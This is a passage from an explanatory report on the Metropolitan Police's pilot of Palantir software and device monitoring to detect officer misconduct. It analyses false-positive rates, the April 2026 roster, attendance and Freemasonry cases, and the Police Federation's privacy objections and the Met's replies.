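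A rule check looks for a record of the act itself. Suppose the roster system shows that on a Monday Constable Reed changed his own entry for the previous day from a rest day to an overtime shift, but his building pass shows no activity that Sunday. This is suspicious, though Reed might have been guarding a crime scene all day and corrected the roster at his sergeant's request. An investigator can ask the sergeant and look for the crime scene log, which will probably either greatly strengthen the suspicion or remove it within a day or two.

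A prediction infers a risk from facts that are innocent in themselves. Reed's 33 missed shifts break no rule if he was ill, and a declared second job doesn't either, so flagging him for the combination is still a prediction, even though the rule is very simple. If the investigator finds that Reed had stopped working at the gym, the suspicion that he worked there while off sick disappears. But if the Met has only a general belief that absent officers are more likely to be corrupt, the investigator has no particular allegation to check. The investigator can only look through Reed's phone, expenses and complaints for something else, and Reed has no obvious way to show that there is nothing to find.

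Both methods can use the same data. Feldman reported for the radio station LBC, in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified*, that by April the Met had analysed sickness, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints. Expenses and building access suit rule checks well. Overtime could be used in either method, depending on whether the Met compares a claim with the hours an officer worked or treats a large total as suspicious in itself.

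Most of the cases that the Met announced in April involved the shift roster or office attendance, where it could look for the breach directly, so they do little to confirm the correlation it had claimed in February. Catching an officer who changed a roster entry shows that checking roster entries works, but it doesn't show that sickness is linked to misconduct.

### Why a fairly accurate test can be wrong most of the time

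When almost everyone is innocent, predictions can also flag more innocent officers than guilty ones. The figures in the following example are invented because the Met has not published an error rate.

In a hypothetical workforce of 46,000 people, 1% are guilty of serious misconduct. That makes 460 guilty people and 45,540 innocent ones. The software flags 80% of the guilty, which is 368 people, and misses the other 92. It also wrongly flags 5% of the innocent, which is 2,277 people. Only 368 of the 2,645 people it flags, or about 14%, are guilty.

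The 1% is a plausible guess. The Met attributes about 500 departures a year, roughly 1% of its workforce, to its tougher standards. Not all of those people will have committed serious misconduct, and the Met will have missed others who did.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how often the software flags innocent people:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
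|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,554 | 368 | 7% |
| 5% | 2,277 | 368 | 14% |
| 2% | 911 | 368 | 29% |
| 1% | 455 | 368 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 46 | 368 | 89% |

Catching more of the guilty makes little difference. If the software caught all 460 of them and still wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent, the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 14% to 17%. That share depends much more on how common the behaviour is. If 5% of the workforce were guilty instead of 1%, about 46% of the flags would be correct. A check for minor roster abuse could therefore be right far more often than a search for corrupt officers, even if the software were equally accurate at both.

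The example probably overstates how well the software would work. In Chicago, flagging 5% of the force caught 22% of the officers with on-duty misconduct, far below the example's 80%.

In the example, a flagged person is still 14 times as likely to be guilty as someone picked at random, so an investigator with limited time would be right to start with the flagged group. But it would be a mistake to conclude from a flag that the person is probably guilty.

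### What human review can repair

The Met's answer to such worries is that people make the decisions. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers can find out.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that investigators check all 2,645 flagged people against good independent evidence, such as emails, door records and supervisors' accounts. They keep 90% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent under suspicion. That leaves 331 guilty people and 228 innocent ones, so 59% of the remaining suspects are guilty. The review has cleared about 2,000 innocent people, but the other 228 would still need the disciplinary process to clear them.

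The review works because the investigators learn something beyond the absence rate that triggered the flag. If they see only that rate, they have no good way to tell the two groups apart. They may then trust the software because it usually seems sensible, or dismiss flags about colleagues they like.

Reviewing 2,645 people at half a day each would occupy about six investigators for a year, so a force under pressure to show results might be tempted to spend only ten minutes on each.

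Even good reviewers won't see the 92 guilty people the software missed unless someone reports them another way. Reviewers may also have to ask an innocent officer about an operation, a breakdown or a divorce before they can clear them, which is intrusive even if the officer is cleared.

### Officers who are ill, disabled or overworked

An average error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The Met's freedom of information reply lists 2,063 officers who took sick leave for stress or other mental health reasons in 2023, up from 979 in 2020. Their absences averaged 53 days. An officer absent for 53 days in a six-month period misses about 29% of it, which is over the 20% threshold in Reed's example.

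These officers would make up less than 5% of the imaginary workforce. But if a sickness rule wrongly flagged half of them, they would account for around 1,000 of the 2,277 wrong flags. Disabled officers whose conditions cause regular absences would face a similar problem, which could recur every time the Met ran the rule. In its impact assessment, seen by Computer Weekly, the Met wrote that it would analyse health data for "adverse sickness leave patterns". Software probably could not pick out an adverse pattern from dates alone without also picking out many people who were simply ill.

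Matthews (2026) made this argument in the most detail in *Watched, not led*. Matthews, a member of the national Federation's board, accepted that there was an obvious case for joining up the Met's data and that the force had missed warning signs about dangerous officers. But he objected to treating signs that someone needs help as signs of misconduct. An officer's absences might come from trauma or caring for a relative, and a change in their finances might come from a divorce or childcare costs.

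He also questioned whether high overtime points to misconduct. He cited accounts from officers that the Met cancels about 20,000 rest days a month to meet demand, but added "if accurate". That would be about two cancelled days a month for every three officers. If the figure is roughly right, many officers with unusually high overtime have it because the Met told them to work on their rest days.

The Chicago research partly answers another of his points, that officers in busy, proactive jobs attract more complaints. When Stoddard and colleagues adjusted their on-duty scores for arrests, stops and assignments, 456 of the 632 flagged officers were still flagged, so most had not been flagged merely because they were active.

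Matthews also worried that data shaped by past unfairness would lead to more of it. Supervisors at the Met have been more likely to refer ethnic minority officers for misconduct. The evidence from Chicago is mixed. When the researchers set the off-duty model to flag 2% of the force, it flagged 3.6% of Black officers and 1.4% of white officers. About a quarter of the flagged officers in each group then received an off-duty complaint, so the flags were about equally accurate by that measure. But the complaint rates could also be similar if people were quicker to complain about Black officers. The researchers looked for such a bias and found no sign of it, but acknowledged that their data could not settle the question.

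Perhaps the most serious risk is that officers will hide their problems. Officers who expect sick leave to count against them may come to work unwell or avoid telling a supervisor about stress, and the Met would then lose the early warning it wanted. In April, the London Federation raised a related fear that the Met would use the data to question overtime claims and sickness absence.

The Met replies that spotting problems early also lets it offer support. This argument has some merit. Stoddard and colleagues found that officers at high risk of on-duty misconduct also tended to be at high risk of trouble off duty, and suggested that treating problems like trauma or substance abuse might reduce both. A supervisor who learns that a constable has worked too many hours and is now repeatedly off sick could help. A wrong flag also does much less harm when it leads to an unnecessary offer of counselling.

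But officers have little reason to believe that being flagged will lead to support. The Met's April announcement gave numbers for arrests, misconduct assessments and prevention notices, but not for officers it had helped. Matthews wanted the Met to keep welfare data separate from misconduct data and to give staff associations meaningful oversight. Complete separation would make it harder to catch someone who claims sick pay while working elsewhere. A partial separation could address this by letting Professional Standards see the dates of an absence only when it had a specific reason to compare them with other records, and sending general patterns of sickness to occupational health.

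## April 2026: the week of checks and what the Met said it found

In the week before 27 April 2026, the Met announced that its Professionalism Directorate had just spent a week looking for misconduct with the help of new technology. The Metropolitan Police listed these results:

| Alleged breach | Officers | Action so far |
|---|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime | 2 | Arrested |
| Serious corruption and crime | 2 | Suspended, with notices of investigation for gross misconduct |
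| Abuse of the shift roster | 98 | Under assessment for misconduct or gross misconduct |
| Abuse of the shift roster | About 500 | Prevention notices |
| Low office attendance (chief inspectors to chief superintendents) | 42 | Under assessment for misconduct |
| Undeclared Freemasonry | 12 | Under investigation for gross misconduct |
| Undeclared Freemasonry | 30 | Prevention notices |

By 27 April, arrests had risen to three and the alleged offences included rape, according to Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026).

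The original figures add up to about 686 officers, or 2.2% of the Met's 31,181 officers in March. Around 530 of them received only a prevention notice, the written warning outside the formal disciplinary procedure. The Met had arrested, or was investigating or assessing, the other 156, who made up 0.5% of its officers. All of these were allegations or suspicions, and no panel had yet heard any of the cases.

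The Met did not say whether anyone appears in more than one group. A superintendent who rarely came to the office, for example, might also have a misleading roster. Any overlap can't change the total much, because the roster cases alone account for about 598 officers. Even if everyone else on the list were also a roster case, the share would only fall to 1.9%.

The announcement mentioned no civilian staff, although the pilot covered thousands of them. Perhaps the Met started with officers, or used the word loosely.

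### The shift roster

The Met described the roster cases as abuse "for personal or financial gain" but did not explain how anyone gains from a roster. In an older case that was not part of the April checks, the line manager of Gary Waite, a former detective sergeant, explained that entries in the duty system, CARMS, link directly to pay and annual leave (Metropolitan Police, *Panel Findings*, 2026). Officers normally book themselves on and off duty, but a supervisor can also book for them.

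Waite recorded one of his constables as on duty at least nine times in 2022 and 2023 when the man was not at work. The constable was paid for those days without using leave. The line manager found out after a stabbing, when he needed officers to deploy and learned that one of those listed as on duty was in Pakistan. He told the panel that such false entries could leave the public with less protection during a serious incident, because the system shows more officers than are on duty.

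Officers could get similar benefits by changing their own entries. They might record a rest day as an overtime shift, enter a later finishing time than the real one, or take a day off without booking it as leave. The Met has not said which of these it found in April, or why it assessed 98 officers for misconduct and sent the other 500 a notice.

These flags almost certainly came from rule checks, which look for a record of the breach itself, rather than from predictions about who might misbehave. The roster would be the main source. If it logs changes, an analyst could search for officers who had edited their own shifts after working them. Comparing the roster with door records, logins or overtime claims could show days when an officer was rostered but left no other trace.

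A mismatch of this kind still doesn't prove dishonesty. Waite said he was compensating the constable for unclaimed overtime, and a retired officer said this was common practice. The panel rejected the explanation, partly because the constable had saved up enough rest days to take instead. According to the IOPC's *Former Met detective would have been dismissed over false duty bookings* (2026), WhatsApp messages proved that Waite knew the constable was abroad. In other teams, though, a sergeant may have been repaying unpaid hours, improperly but with good intentions, and the roster entries would look the same. If the practice was widespread, that might help explain why the Met dealt with most of the roster cases by sending a notice.

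Some of these entries may be among the 7,000 anomalies that Jukes mentioned in June, but he did not say how many of those came from the roster.

### Office attendance

The Met's hybrid working policy requires operational officers to spend 80% to 100% of their working time in the office, which means at least 16 days out of 20. The Met accused 42 senior leaders of "serious non-compliance". Its description of the worst cases is muddled, but almost certainly means that some of them came in less than 40% of the time, or fewer than eight days in 20. The Met did not say how many fell that low.

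The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026) said the 42 had falsely claimed to be in the office, which the Met did not allege in its announcement. A chief inspector could break the attendance rule openly, by working from home four days a week and recording it in a shared calendar. Lying about attendance would be a separate and more serious breach.

This was also a rule check well suited to joined records. The software can combine the roster with door records to calculate the share of an officer's working days on which their pass opened a Met building.

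The result can be too low for innocent reasons. A chief superintendent who spent Tuesday at City Hall, Wednesday in court and Thursday at a council's offices would have worked all three days without entering a Met building. Someone who follows a colleague through an open door may also leave no record. Such gaps could easily turn a true attendance of 85% into 70%, but would rarely bring it below 40%. The lowest figures are therefore the strongest evidence, provided that investigators checked for explanations such as an agreed disability adjustment. It is also unclear whether all 42 held operational posts, and the Met gave no attendance requirement for other roles.

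### Undeclared Freemasonry

Freemasonry is a fraternal organisation whose members meet in local lodges. Met officers already had to declare associations that might compromise their integrity or damage the force's reputation. In November 2025 the Met extended this duty to past or present membership of any hierarchical organisation that keeps its membership confidential and requires members to "support and protect each other". It announced the change on 11 December and named the Freemasons as an example.

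The Met reasoned that an officer might have to investigate, promote or discipline a fellow Freemason, and that it could only prevent this conflict of interest if it knew both were members. The idea of requiring police officers to register such memberships came from a 2021 recommendation by an independent panel on the 1987 murder of Daniel Morgan. The panel had found no evidence that Masonic connections played a part in the murder. A police and Home Office working group that considered the recommendation found no evidence for treating Freemasonry as a significant factor in police corruption.

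When the Met returned to the question in 2025, it found 27 intelligence reports about Freemasons since 2022. Most were anonymous, and some claimed that members had given each other overtime or influenced promotions. In a staff survey, 66% of respondents supported adding Freemasonry to the policy, but only 4.3% of the workforce answered. This was decent evidence that some colleagues distrusted Freemasons in the force, but much weaker evidence that the distrust was justified.

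The United Grand Lodge of England, which governs Freemasonry for men, challenged the duty in the High Court together with two women's orders and two anonymous Met officers. On 17 February 2026 the judge refused them permission to proceed. Mr Justice Chamberlain (2026), in *United Grand Lodge of England v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, held that none of their arguments had a realistic chance of success:

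- **Police regulations.** A force can impose lasting restrictions on officers' private lives if it designs them to secure the proper exercise of a constable's functions. Avoiding bias, or the appearance of it, met that test.
- **Human rights.** Chamberlain assumed, without deciding, that the duty interfered with the officers' rights to privacy, expression and association. He considered the interference modest and justified. Freemasons could continue to serve, and only five vetted people had access to the central record of declarations.
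- **Data protection.** The Met's published policies explained clearly enough why it was collecting the information and how it would use it. Vetting already required officers to disclose much more intimate details.
- **Discrimination.** The duty applied to any organisation with the same features, whatever its members believed.

A week later the United Grand Lodge of England announced that it would not appeal, although it thought the judgment contained some legal and factual errors (*Freemasons To Showcase Modern Freemasonry After Judicial Review Application Turned Down*, 2026).

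The ruling therefore supports the Met's demand for declarations. It did not address how the Met could search for people who had not made one. Chamberlain said the Met did not know who the remaining Freemasons were, which was one reason he thought misconduct proceedings were unlikely in the months before a full hearing. About two months later, the Met said it had evidence against 12 officers and suspicions about another 30.

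By the time of the ruling, 397 officers and staff had declared that they were or had been Freemasons. The claimants counted 442 serving officers who were members. The difference, 45, does not show how many Met officers had not declared their membership, although it is close to the 42 officers flagged in April. The 397 include former members and civilian staff, and the 442 include officers of the separate City of London Police.

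Jukes wrote that the 42 included officers whose activity on Met devices was "associated with a declarable association", which is the best clue to how the Met found them. He gave no examples, but emails arranging a lodge meeting would fit. Once the Met knows that someone is a Freemason, it can simply check whether they have declared it, but working out membership from their use of a phone or laptop takes more guesswork. An officer might email a lodge to hire its hall for a wedding, or be interested in Freemasonry without being a member. The judgment mentions a public Facebook group about London Freemasonry whose members included people who were not Freemasons.

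The Met described the cases of the 30 officers who received notices as "suspected but uncorroborated". These cases are the closest to predictions among the April results, because the Met apparently inferred membership from facts it could not confirm.

The Met was investigating the 12 stronger cases for gross misconduct, but assessing the 42 senior leaders in the attendance cases only for misconduct. Although it had accepted in court that being a Freemason is "low risk" by itself, it was concerned about concealment. Investigators would therefore need to establish that an officer knew about the duty and deliberately ignored it, which is less obvious for someone who left a lodge 20 years ago than for someone who attended a meeting last month.

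### The arrests and suspensions

The smallest group of officers faced the most serious allegations: abuse of authority for sexual purposes, fraud, sexual assault, misconduct in public office (a crime involving serious abuse of an official position) and misuse of police computer systems. The Met did not say which officer it suspected of which offence.

The records behind these cases are harder to guess. A simple rule can flag possible misuse of a database, because an access log shows who opened a record and an investigator can then ask why. Fraud might appear in expenses or overtime claims. But no pattern of sickness or shifts could show that an officer had committed a sexual assault, and evidence of that would have to come from a victim, a witness or something like phone messages. Software may have directed investigators to a suspect whose phone they then searched, but the Met has not described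 any arrest that happened this way. Investigators may also have already suspected some of these officers before the week began.

### How long the Met had been using the software

Several reports made the results sound almost immediate. The BBC's *Met Police criticised over 'intrusive' use of AI* said they came "within a week of Palantir's rollout", and Computer Weekly repeated this in an article that also gave the pilot's actual timeline. The contract had begun in October 2025, six months earlier, and Foundry had been receiving live data about officers and staff since 18 December.

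The mistake probably came from the two periods in the Met's announcement. The force said it had developed the new capability "over recent months" and used it for targeted activity "over the past week". Jukes later called this the "first week of action", a common police term for a short, planned burst of enforcement.

The idea that the software was new is partly true, however, since there was still nothing to test in mid-March. If the first version arrived on 1 April as planned, investigators had been using the dashboards for about three weeks when the Met announced its results. Engineers or analysts could have searched the data earlier, since they would not need finished dashboards to run a query.

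Either some of the work was done before the week of action or the reviews were brief. There were about 640 roster and attendance cases. If each took half a day to check, finishing them in five working days would have required about 64 investigators. The Met has not said how long its staff spent on each case.

### How much the software contributed

In its announcement, the Met credited "these capabilities and technologies" with the results as a whole and did not say which tool had produced which case. Jukes went further in June, writing that the week of action was "based on the information" that the Palantir pilot had highlighted. His examples do not entirely fit that claim.

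He listed an inappropriate relationship between colleagues, undeclared associations, and serious corruption and crime. He left out the roster and attendance cases, which make up 93% of the officers in the announcement and where joining separate records would help most. His list was not meant to be complete, so this doesn't show that Foundry played no part in the omitted cases. But the Met found the relationship during a lawful business monitoring check, and it found at least some of the undeclared associations through activity on Met devices. It had software for monitoring those devices before it hired Palantir.

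The Metropolitan Police Federation had known for several weeks that the Met planned to upgrade that monitoring software, so some of what was new in April could have come from the upgrade. The two systems are also hard to separate, because Hits Radio reported that investigators used both in at least one case from that week.

Foundry probably made the most difference in the attendance cases, because comparing thousands of rosters with door records is tedious without a joined database. It may have helped similarly with the roster cases, though an analyst with access to the roster's log could have found some of them without it. Device monitoring looks more important than Foundry in the Freemason cases, though Foundry perhaps helped to compare names with the declarations. There is too little information about the arrests to judge how much Foundry helped.

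The Met would need to publish how many of the 686 officers it had already suspected, and how many it found only because of Foundry, for anyone to measure the software's contribution properly. It would also need to say how many other people the software flagged whom investigators then cleared. Without that last number, readers can't tell whether the system was very accurate or wrongly flagged thousands of people.

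## 27 April 2026: the Federation's warning and the Met's answer

The Federation responded on Monday 27 April, a few days after the Met announced its results. In the Federation's *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers*, general secretary Matt Cane called the checks "an outrageous and unforgivable invasion of privacy" and accused the force's "Big Brother Bosses" of presuming that officers had done wrong. He objected to the method, but did not dispute the Met's figures or defend the officers it had flagged. He said that nobody wanted bad police officers, and that good officers were the first to say the small minority unfit to serve should go.

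The Federation advised all its members that day to be "extremely cautious about carrying Metropolitan Police issued devices when off duty". Some coverage made the advice sound stronger. The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met* (2026) reported a warning not to use work devices off duty, and Police Professional's headline was about not taking work phones home. The Federation did warn of "risks" in taking devices home, but did not tell anyone to leave them at work. An officer could follow its advice by switching the phone off at the end of a shift.

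The Federation also said it was taking urgent legal advice and would consider legal action under Article 8, the right to respect for private life. It questioned whether the monitoring complied with data protection law. It did not set the Met a deadline or list the changes that would satisfy it.

### What the Federation knew beforehand

The Federation complained that the Met had not told it about plans to use Palantir's AI to analyse officers' movements. It had probably heard of Palantir before April, however, because the Met had confirmed the pilot nine weeks earlier and the national Federation had publicly criticised it at the time.

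In a narrower, more detailed complaint, Cane said the Federation had known for several weeks that the Met intended to upgrade its lawful business monitoring software, which the force uses to monitor its own phones and computers. But he said nobody had said the upgrade would include Palantir's AI.

This is easier to believe because in February the Met had described the pilot to Police Professional as a way of finding patterns in sickness, absence and overtime, without mentioning phones, laptops or building passes. A Federation representative who read that description would have expected software for analysing personnel records and had no particular reason to connect it with an upgrade to device monitoring.

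It is unclear whether the upgrade included Palantir. On 27 April the Met said the new technology worked "alongside Lawful Business Monitoring", which suggests that they are two separate systems. If so, Cane may have been wrong about the technical arrangement. His main point would still hold, because investigators had used the two together and the Federation says the Met never told it this would happen.

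The Met's impact assessment also supports him. Computer Weekly found that the Met answered "Considered and not required" when asked on the form whether the project team planned to consult the people whose data it would process. On 31 March 2026 the force's data protection officer recommended open communication with the workforce, including a document explaining the project and answers to likely questions. The officer added that the Met was using the data for a new purpose and would have to tell people so. By then, more than three months after live data began to enter Foundry, the Met had apparently done little to inform or consult the workforce.

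One officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met had posted a "very harshly written" message on its intranet, which colleagues had opened hoping for reassurance that the force was not spying on them. There is no public copy of the message and no date for it, so it is unclear whether it is the document that the data protection officer had asked for.

The Federation's account of its dealings with the Met relies on Cane's statements. Computer Weekly later asked the Federation about consultation and got no reply. But the Met does not appear to have contradicted Cane, and it would have had an obvious reason to do so if it had briefed the Federation properly.

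### What the Met can record on a work device

The Met was monitoring its devices well before it hired Palantir. In 2022 the national police inspectorate told the force to have full monitoring of its IT by the following March, partly to help identify corrupt officers. MOPAC then approved VigilancePro, at a forecast cost of £2.9 million over five years. According to *PCD 1312*, the Mayor of London's published record of the decision, the software would cover mobile devices, and the Met could use what it found in misconduct, criminal and performance meetings. Almost every force in England and Wales had such monitoring or was introducing it. The contract could be extended to October 2027, so the upgrade Cane mentioned may have been an upgrade of VigilancePro.

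Software of this type usually runs as a small program on each laptop or phone, which notes what the user does and sends a record to a central store. VigilancePro's *Maintaining Professional Standards*, a datasheet for police customers, lists activities, content and location among the information it gathers. On a work device this could include:

- **Log-ins and searches.** The software can record when Constable Reed, the invented officer from earlier, unlocks his laptop, which police systems he opens and whom he looks up.
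- **Messages and email.** It may capture the text as well as the sender and time. Encryption gives little protection here, because an app such as WhatsApp scrambles a message only while it travels between phones. A program on the phone itself can potentially read what Reed reads.
- **Calls.** The numbers and times are available to the Met anyway, since it pays the phone bill.
- **Files and photographs.** Deleting a file may not remove the evidence. In April 2026 investigators discovered that James Deller, the head of the Met's volunteer officers, had used his work phone to photograph intimate images the previous summer. He had deleted the copies from that phone, according to Hits Radio.
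- **Location.** A phone can work out its position from satellites, nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts, often to within a few metres. A laptop usually has to rely on Wi-Fi or its internet connection, which can be much less precise.

The Met may use far fewer of the product's features than the datasheet describes, and it has not published its settings. Each force chooses how much activity to monitor and record, on a scale from low to complete, and can raise the level for one person under investigation. According to VigilancePro's *Maintaining professional standards through Lawful Business Monitoring (LBM)*, a particular action by a user can also trigger closer recording automatically. The Met may get less from a phone than from a laptop, because phones generally restrict what one app can see of another.

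However, the Met has told staff to assume that it monitors their use of every system around the clock. Its policy, disclosed in 2023 in *Freedom of information request reference no*, reads, "You should not expect privacy when using Met systems." The policy also requires anti-corruption investigators to get approval for their work, with some consideration of whether the intrusion is ethical and proportionate.

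So round-the-clock monitoring was not secret in April 2026, but the warning is about the *use* of systems. Reed would understand from it that the Met might read an email he sends at midnight on his work phone. He could easily miss that the Met might also record the phone's location on a Sunday, when he has not touched it since Friday.

### When a device reports off duty, and what leaving it at work prevents

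A locked phone keeps contacting nearby masts while it is switched on, and an app with the right permissions can report its position without anyone touching it. A closed laptop normally sleeps and reports little until someone opens it. Switching a device off is more reliable than disconnecting it from the internet, which may only delay when the force sees the record, because VigilancePro keeps recording offline.

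One long-serving officer told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met wanted to replace its officers' laptops, and that a new one would probably go into a Faraday bag in the garage. The bag, a metal-lined pouch that blocks radio signals, would stop the laptop from communicating, as would turning it off.

Leaving the device in a locker at work protects an officer's movements at home, but not much else:

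| Type of record | Does leaving the device at work prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Where the device is in the evenings and on rest days | Yes |
| Private messages or photographs on the device outside working hours | Yes, because the officer can't use it |
| Anything the officer does on the device during a shift | No |
| Which Met doors the officer's pass opens | No |
| Roster changes, overtime, sickness, expenses and complaints | No |

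The Met could find roster and attendance breaches from shift records and door passes, so the Federation's advice would have made little or no difference to most of the officers flagged that month.

The advice also has drawbacks. Officers who are on call need their phones, and some go straight from home to a job. The officer who mentioned the Faraday bag also complained to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met requires people to use the devices and that "you can get disciplined for not logging in enough". An officer who takes the Federation's advice too far could therefore create the kind of pattern that gets flagged.

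### Whether the Met tracked officers continuously

Cane's most serious factual claim was that the Met was carrying out "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking", which he said "risks monitoring officers when they are off duty, on rest days, or at home". The word "risks" doesn't fit well with the claim of continuous tracking, which would certainly monitor officers at home if they took their phones there. Perhaps the Federation knew what the software could do but not how the Met had configured it.

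There are some reasons to take the claim seriously. The Met had bought device software that can record location. Cane made the claim immediately after describing the planned upgrade, so he may have been relying on something the Met had told the Federation about the upgrade rather than on rumour.

But the Federation published no briefing, screenshot or technical document to support its claim. None of the April cases the Met has described required phone location data. The only location records known to be linked to the new analysis come from building passes, which cannot show where anyone goes after leaving work.

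The Met replied the same day. A spokesperson told The Independent that the technology "brings together data we already lawfully hold to spot patterns of behaviour". The spokesperson said automation, "including the limited use of AI", helped with analysis and did not replace fact-finding and professional judgement by the officers handling each case.

The spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that the Met records where officers' phones go. This silence is only weak evidence that the Met records the location of off-duty phones. A truthful denial could have reassured many officers, but police forces often refuse to discuss monitoring methods in case corrupt officers learn how to avoid them.

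The phrase "already lawfully hold" concerns how the Met obtained the data, but much of the Federation's complaint was about how the Met was now using it. According to Computer Weekly, the Met acknowledged in its impact assessment that it was using personal data for "additional purposes not originally specified", which may or may not be lawful.

The Met monitors the use of its devices day and night, and it bought software that can record where they are. It is unknown whether the Met switched on location recording for the whole workforce, whether the recording continues outside working hours, and whether any of the location data went into Foundry. The Met could answer all three questions without revealing anything about a particular investigation.

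### Overtime, sickness and who decides

Cane also warned that the Met could misuse location data to question overtime claims, sickness absence, performance or conduct "without proper factfinding or context".

For example, suppose Reed claims overtime until 10pm, but his phone arrived home at 8.30pm. He may have invented the extra time, or he may have spent it finishing a witness statement at home. Or suppose he is off sick and his phone is at the seaside all afternoon. This would look bad if he had reported flu, but if he had depression, his doctor might have recommended a day out.

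Location data could also help Reed. If he spent all Sunday guarding a crime scene, he would have left no door record, but a phone log could place him at the cordon.

The Met addresses this fear in its reply, saying that people establish the facts before deciding anything. How thoroughly they did so in April is disputed, because at least one officer who received a prevention notice says a basic check would have cleared up one of the entries.

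The Federation described the questioning of overtime and sickness as a possible misuse of the system, but the Met had listed persistent absence and unusual overtime among the warning signs that the pilot was meant to find. So this part of Cane's warning had already come true, although there is no evidence that investigators used phone locations to question overtime or sickness.

### Whether the monitoring went too far

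Cane called the use of AI "not proportionate, just or proper" but did not explain what a proportionate system would look like. Such a system might use VigilancePro's adjustable settings to record fairly little about most officers and more about those the Met had specific grounds to suspect. The Met could also switch off location recording outside rostered hours and still carry out every roster and attendance check it announced in April.

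The Met's best counterargument is that monitoring only officers already under suspicion will never uncover misconduct by anyone else. Deller misused a work phone in July and August 2025, but this was not discovered until the operation in April. Colleagues were unlikely to notice, because Deller had copied the images in private and then deleted them.

That is a good reason to monitor what officers do on police devices, but a much weaker one for recording where those devices are at weekends. The Federation's case would probably have been stronger if it had separated the two. Cane instead attacked the use of AI on officers in general, which made it harder to tell whether the Federation would accept any automated search for misconduct.

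He also asked what "checks and balances" were in place. The question was fair because, as of the last dated entry in the impact assessment, the Met had not yet introduced logs of who looked at which records in Foundry.

### Officers, civilian staff and the effect on morale

Cane predicted that the monitoring would seriously damage trust and "already plummeting morale". The officers who spoke anonymously to Colbert and Osborne-Crowley sounded upset, and the long-serving officer called the system "very Big Brother" and said the Met had signed the contract "essentially without telling us". But these are the views of a few people who chose to talk to journalists, and neither the Federation nor the Met has published a survey on the subject.

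Their comments also show how little officers knew about the system. The long-serving officer believed that it "scans all electronic information that the Met have on its staff", well beyond the 90 data sources in the Met's plan. Another source had heard that the Met was discussing with a union whether to install Palantir software on civilian staff's devices. This is possible, but Foundry normally copies records from other systems and doesn't need a program on anyone's laptop. The source may have been thinking of the upgraded monitoring software. The data protection officer had recommended a simple set of questions and answers, which could have cleared up much of this.

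The Public and Commercial Services union (PCS), which represents civil servants and some police staff, partly confirmed the story, saying the Met had told it informally that it intended to start monitoring staff but had not specified the software or begun a formal consultation. The word "start" is odd because the Met's monitoring policy had covered police staff since at least 2023, and its impact assessment for the pilot had covered them since November 2025. Either the Met was planning something additional for civilian staff, or the union did not know how much the Met was already monitoring its members.

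Matthews, the national Federation board member who wrote about the pilot in May, explained more fully how monitoring might harm morale. He argued that officers accept scrutiny when they feel their employer treats them fairly, but experience it as punishment when they are exhausted and mistrusted. They might then avoid proactive work, hesitate in uncertain situations and spend more time documenting routine decisions to protect themselves, and the public would get a worse service.

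Matthews cited research linking electronic monitoring at work to stress and lower trust, and noted that resignations made up 53.1% of officer departures in the year to March 2025. The pilot began seven months later, so the figure shows that forces already had trouble keeping officers, but not whether the pilot had any effect.

He was also annoyed about money. The Met's budget for Connect, its records and case management system, had risen from £171 million to £334 million, and officers found that it slowed them down at first. Matthews thought they would resent further spending on software while the force cancelled their rest days. The Palantir pilot's published price was under £500,000, so officers would resent what they saw as the Met's priorities more than the cost.

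He argued more broadly that the Met was using surveillance to make up for poor leadership. If a whole team has high sickness and many complaints, he said, managers should ask what the job is doing to the team as well as which officer is to blame. This is close to what the Met said it wanted from its "public health approach", and Foundry could probably produce a report on such teams easily. But in April the Met publicised arrests and misconduct assessments, and did not announce finding any badly run teams.

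### Who defended the checks

The Met's leaders gave the clearest defence of the monitoring. Rowley said that joining up the data allowed the force to "identify risk earlier, act faster and be fairer and more consistent". Consistency deserved more attention than it got, because a sergeant may overlook a friend's false roster entry, and few constables would report a chief superintendent for staying at home. A rule in a database applies to all of them, and 42 of the officers flagged in April were senior leaders.

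The Metropolitan Police also pointed to public support for its use of technology, with around 80% of people backing live facial recognition and 85% backing police drones. Those figures concern technology that police use on the public, and don't measure whether Londoners or officers support analysing constables' sickness records.

In June, Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams said the pilot had already strengthened the force's professional standards work, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). Rowley argued in a speech that the pilot had made the Met less dependent on complaints from colleagues and the public.

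Outside the leadership, Matthews conceded that Rowley's argument "has merit". Some rank-and-file officers may well have agreed. Reports of wrongdoing from inside the Met had more than tripled in three years, so many of its people clearly wanted the force to deal with bad colleagues. But officers who approved of the checks had little reason to contact a journalist.

### The Federation's later statements

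The Federation returned to the subject in May, when MOPAC blocked a £50 million contract between the Met and Palantir. In *AI*, the Federation welcomed "this decisive intervention of the Mayor's office". It said officers had suffered "sleepless nights and anxiety" on learning that their bosses were "secretly monitoring their movements", and that chief officers would need some time to rebuild trust. It repeated that unfit officers should not be in the police, and added that processes already existed to deal with them.

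The word "secretly" is only partly accurate, given what the Met had told staff in 2023 and journalists in February. The Federation offered no new evidence of location tracking, and this time it did not mention legal action or repeat its advice about devices.

The Federation was celebrating a decision that had little to do with its complaint. The London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026) describes a deal to automate intelligence analysis, which MOPAC blocked because the Met had seriously considered only one supplier. MOPAC did not find that the Met had violated its officers' privacy. The decision did not end the pilot either, and in June MOPAC allowed the Met to continue it for another 12 months.

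On 2 December 2026 Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir's British business, told the London Assembly's police committee that the pilot on "integrity problems within the Met" was still running (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*). At the same meeting Anna Cardoso of the human rights group Liberty said that freedom of information requests were not revealing enough about how police use AI. She said all 43 forces in England and Wales had signed up in 2023 to a national standard for publishing details of their algorithms, but very few were following it.

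The Federation does not appear to have made another public statement about the monitoring between May and early December. In April it promised members further guidance if they needed it, and it may have given them some privately, since its website has a members-only section.

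## Whether the monitoring was lawful

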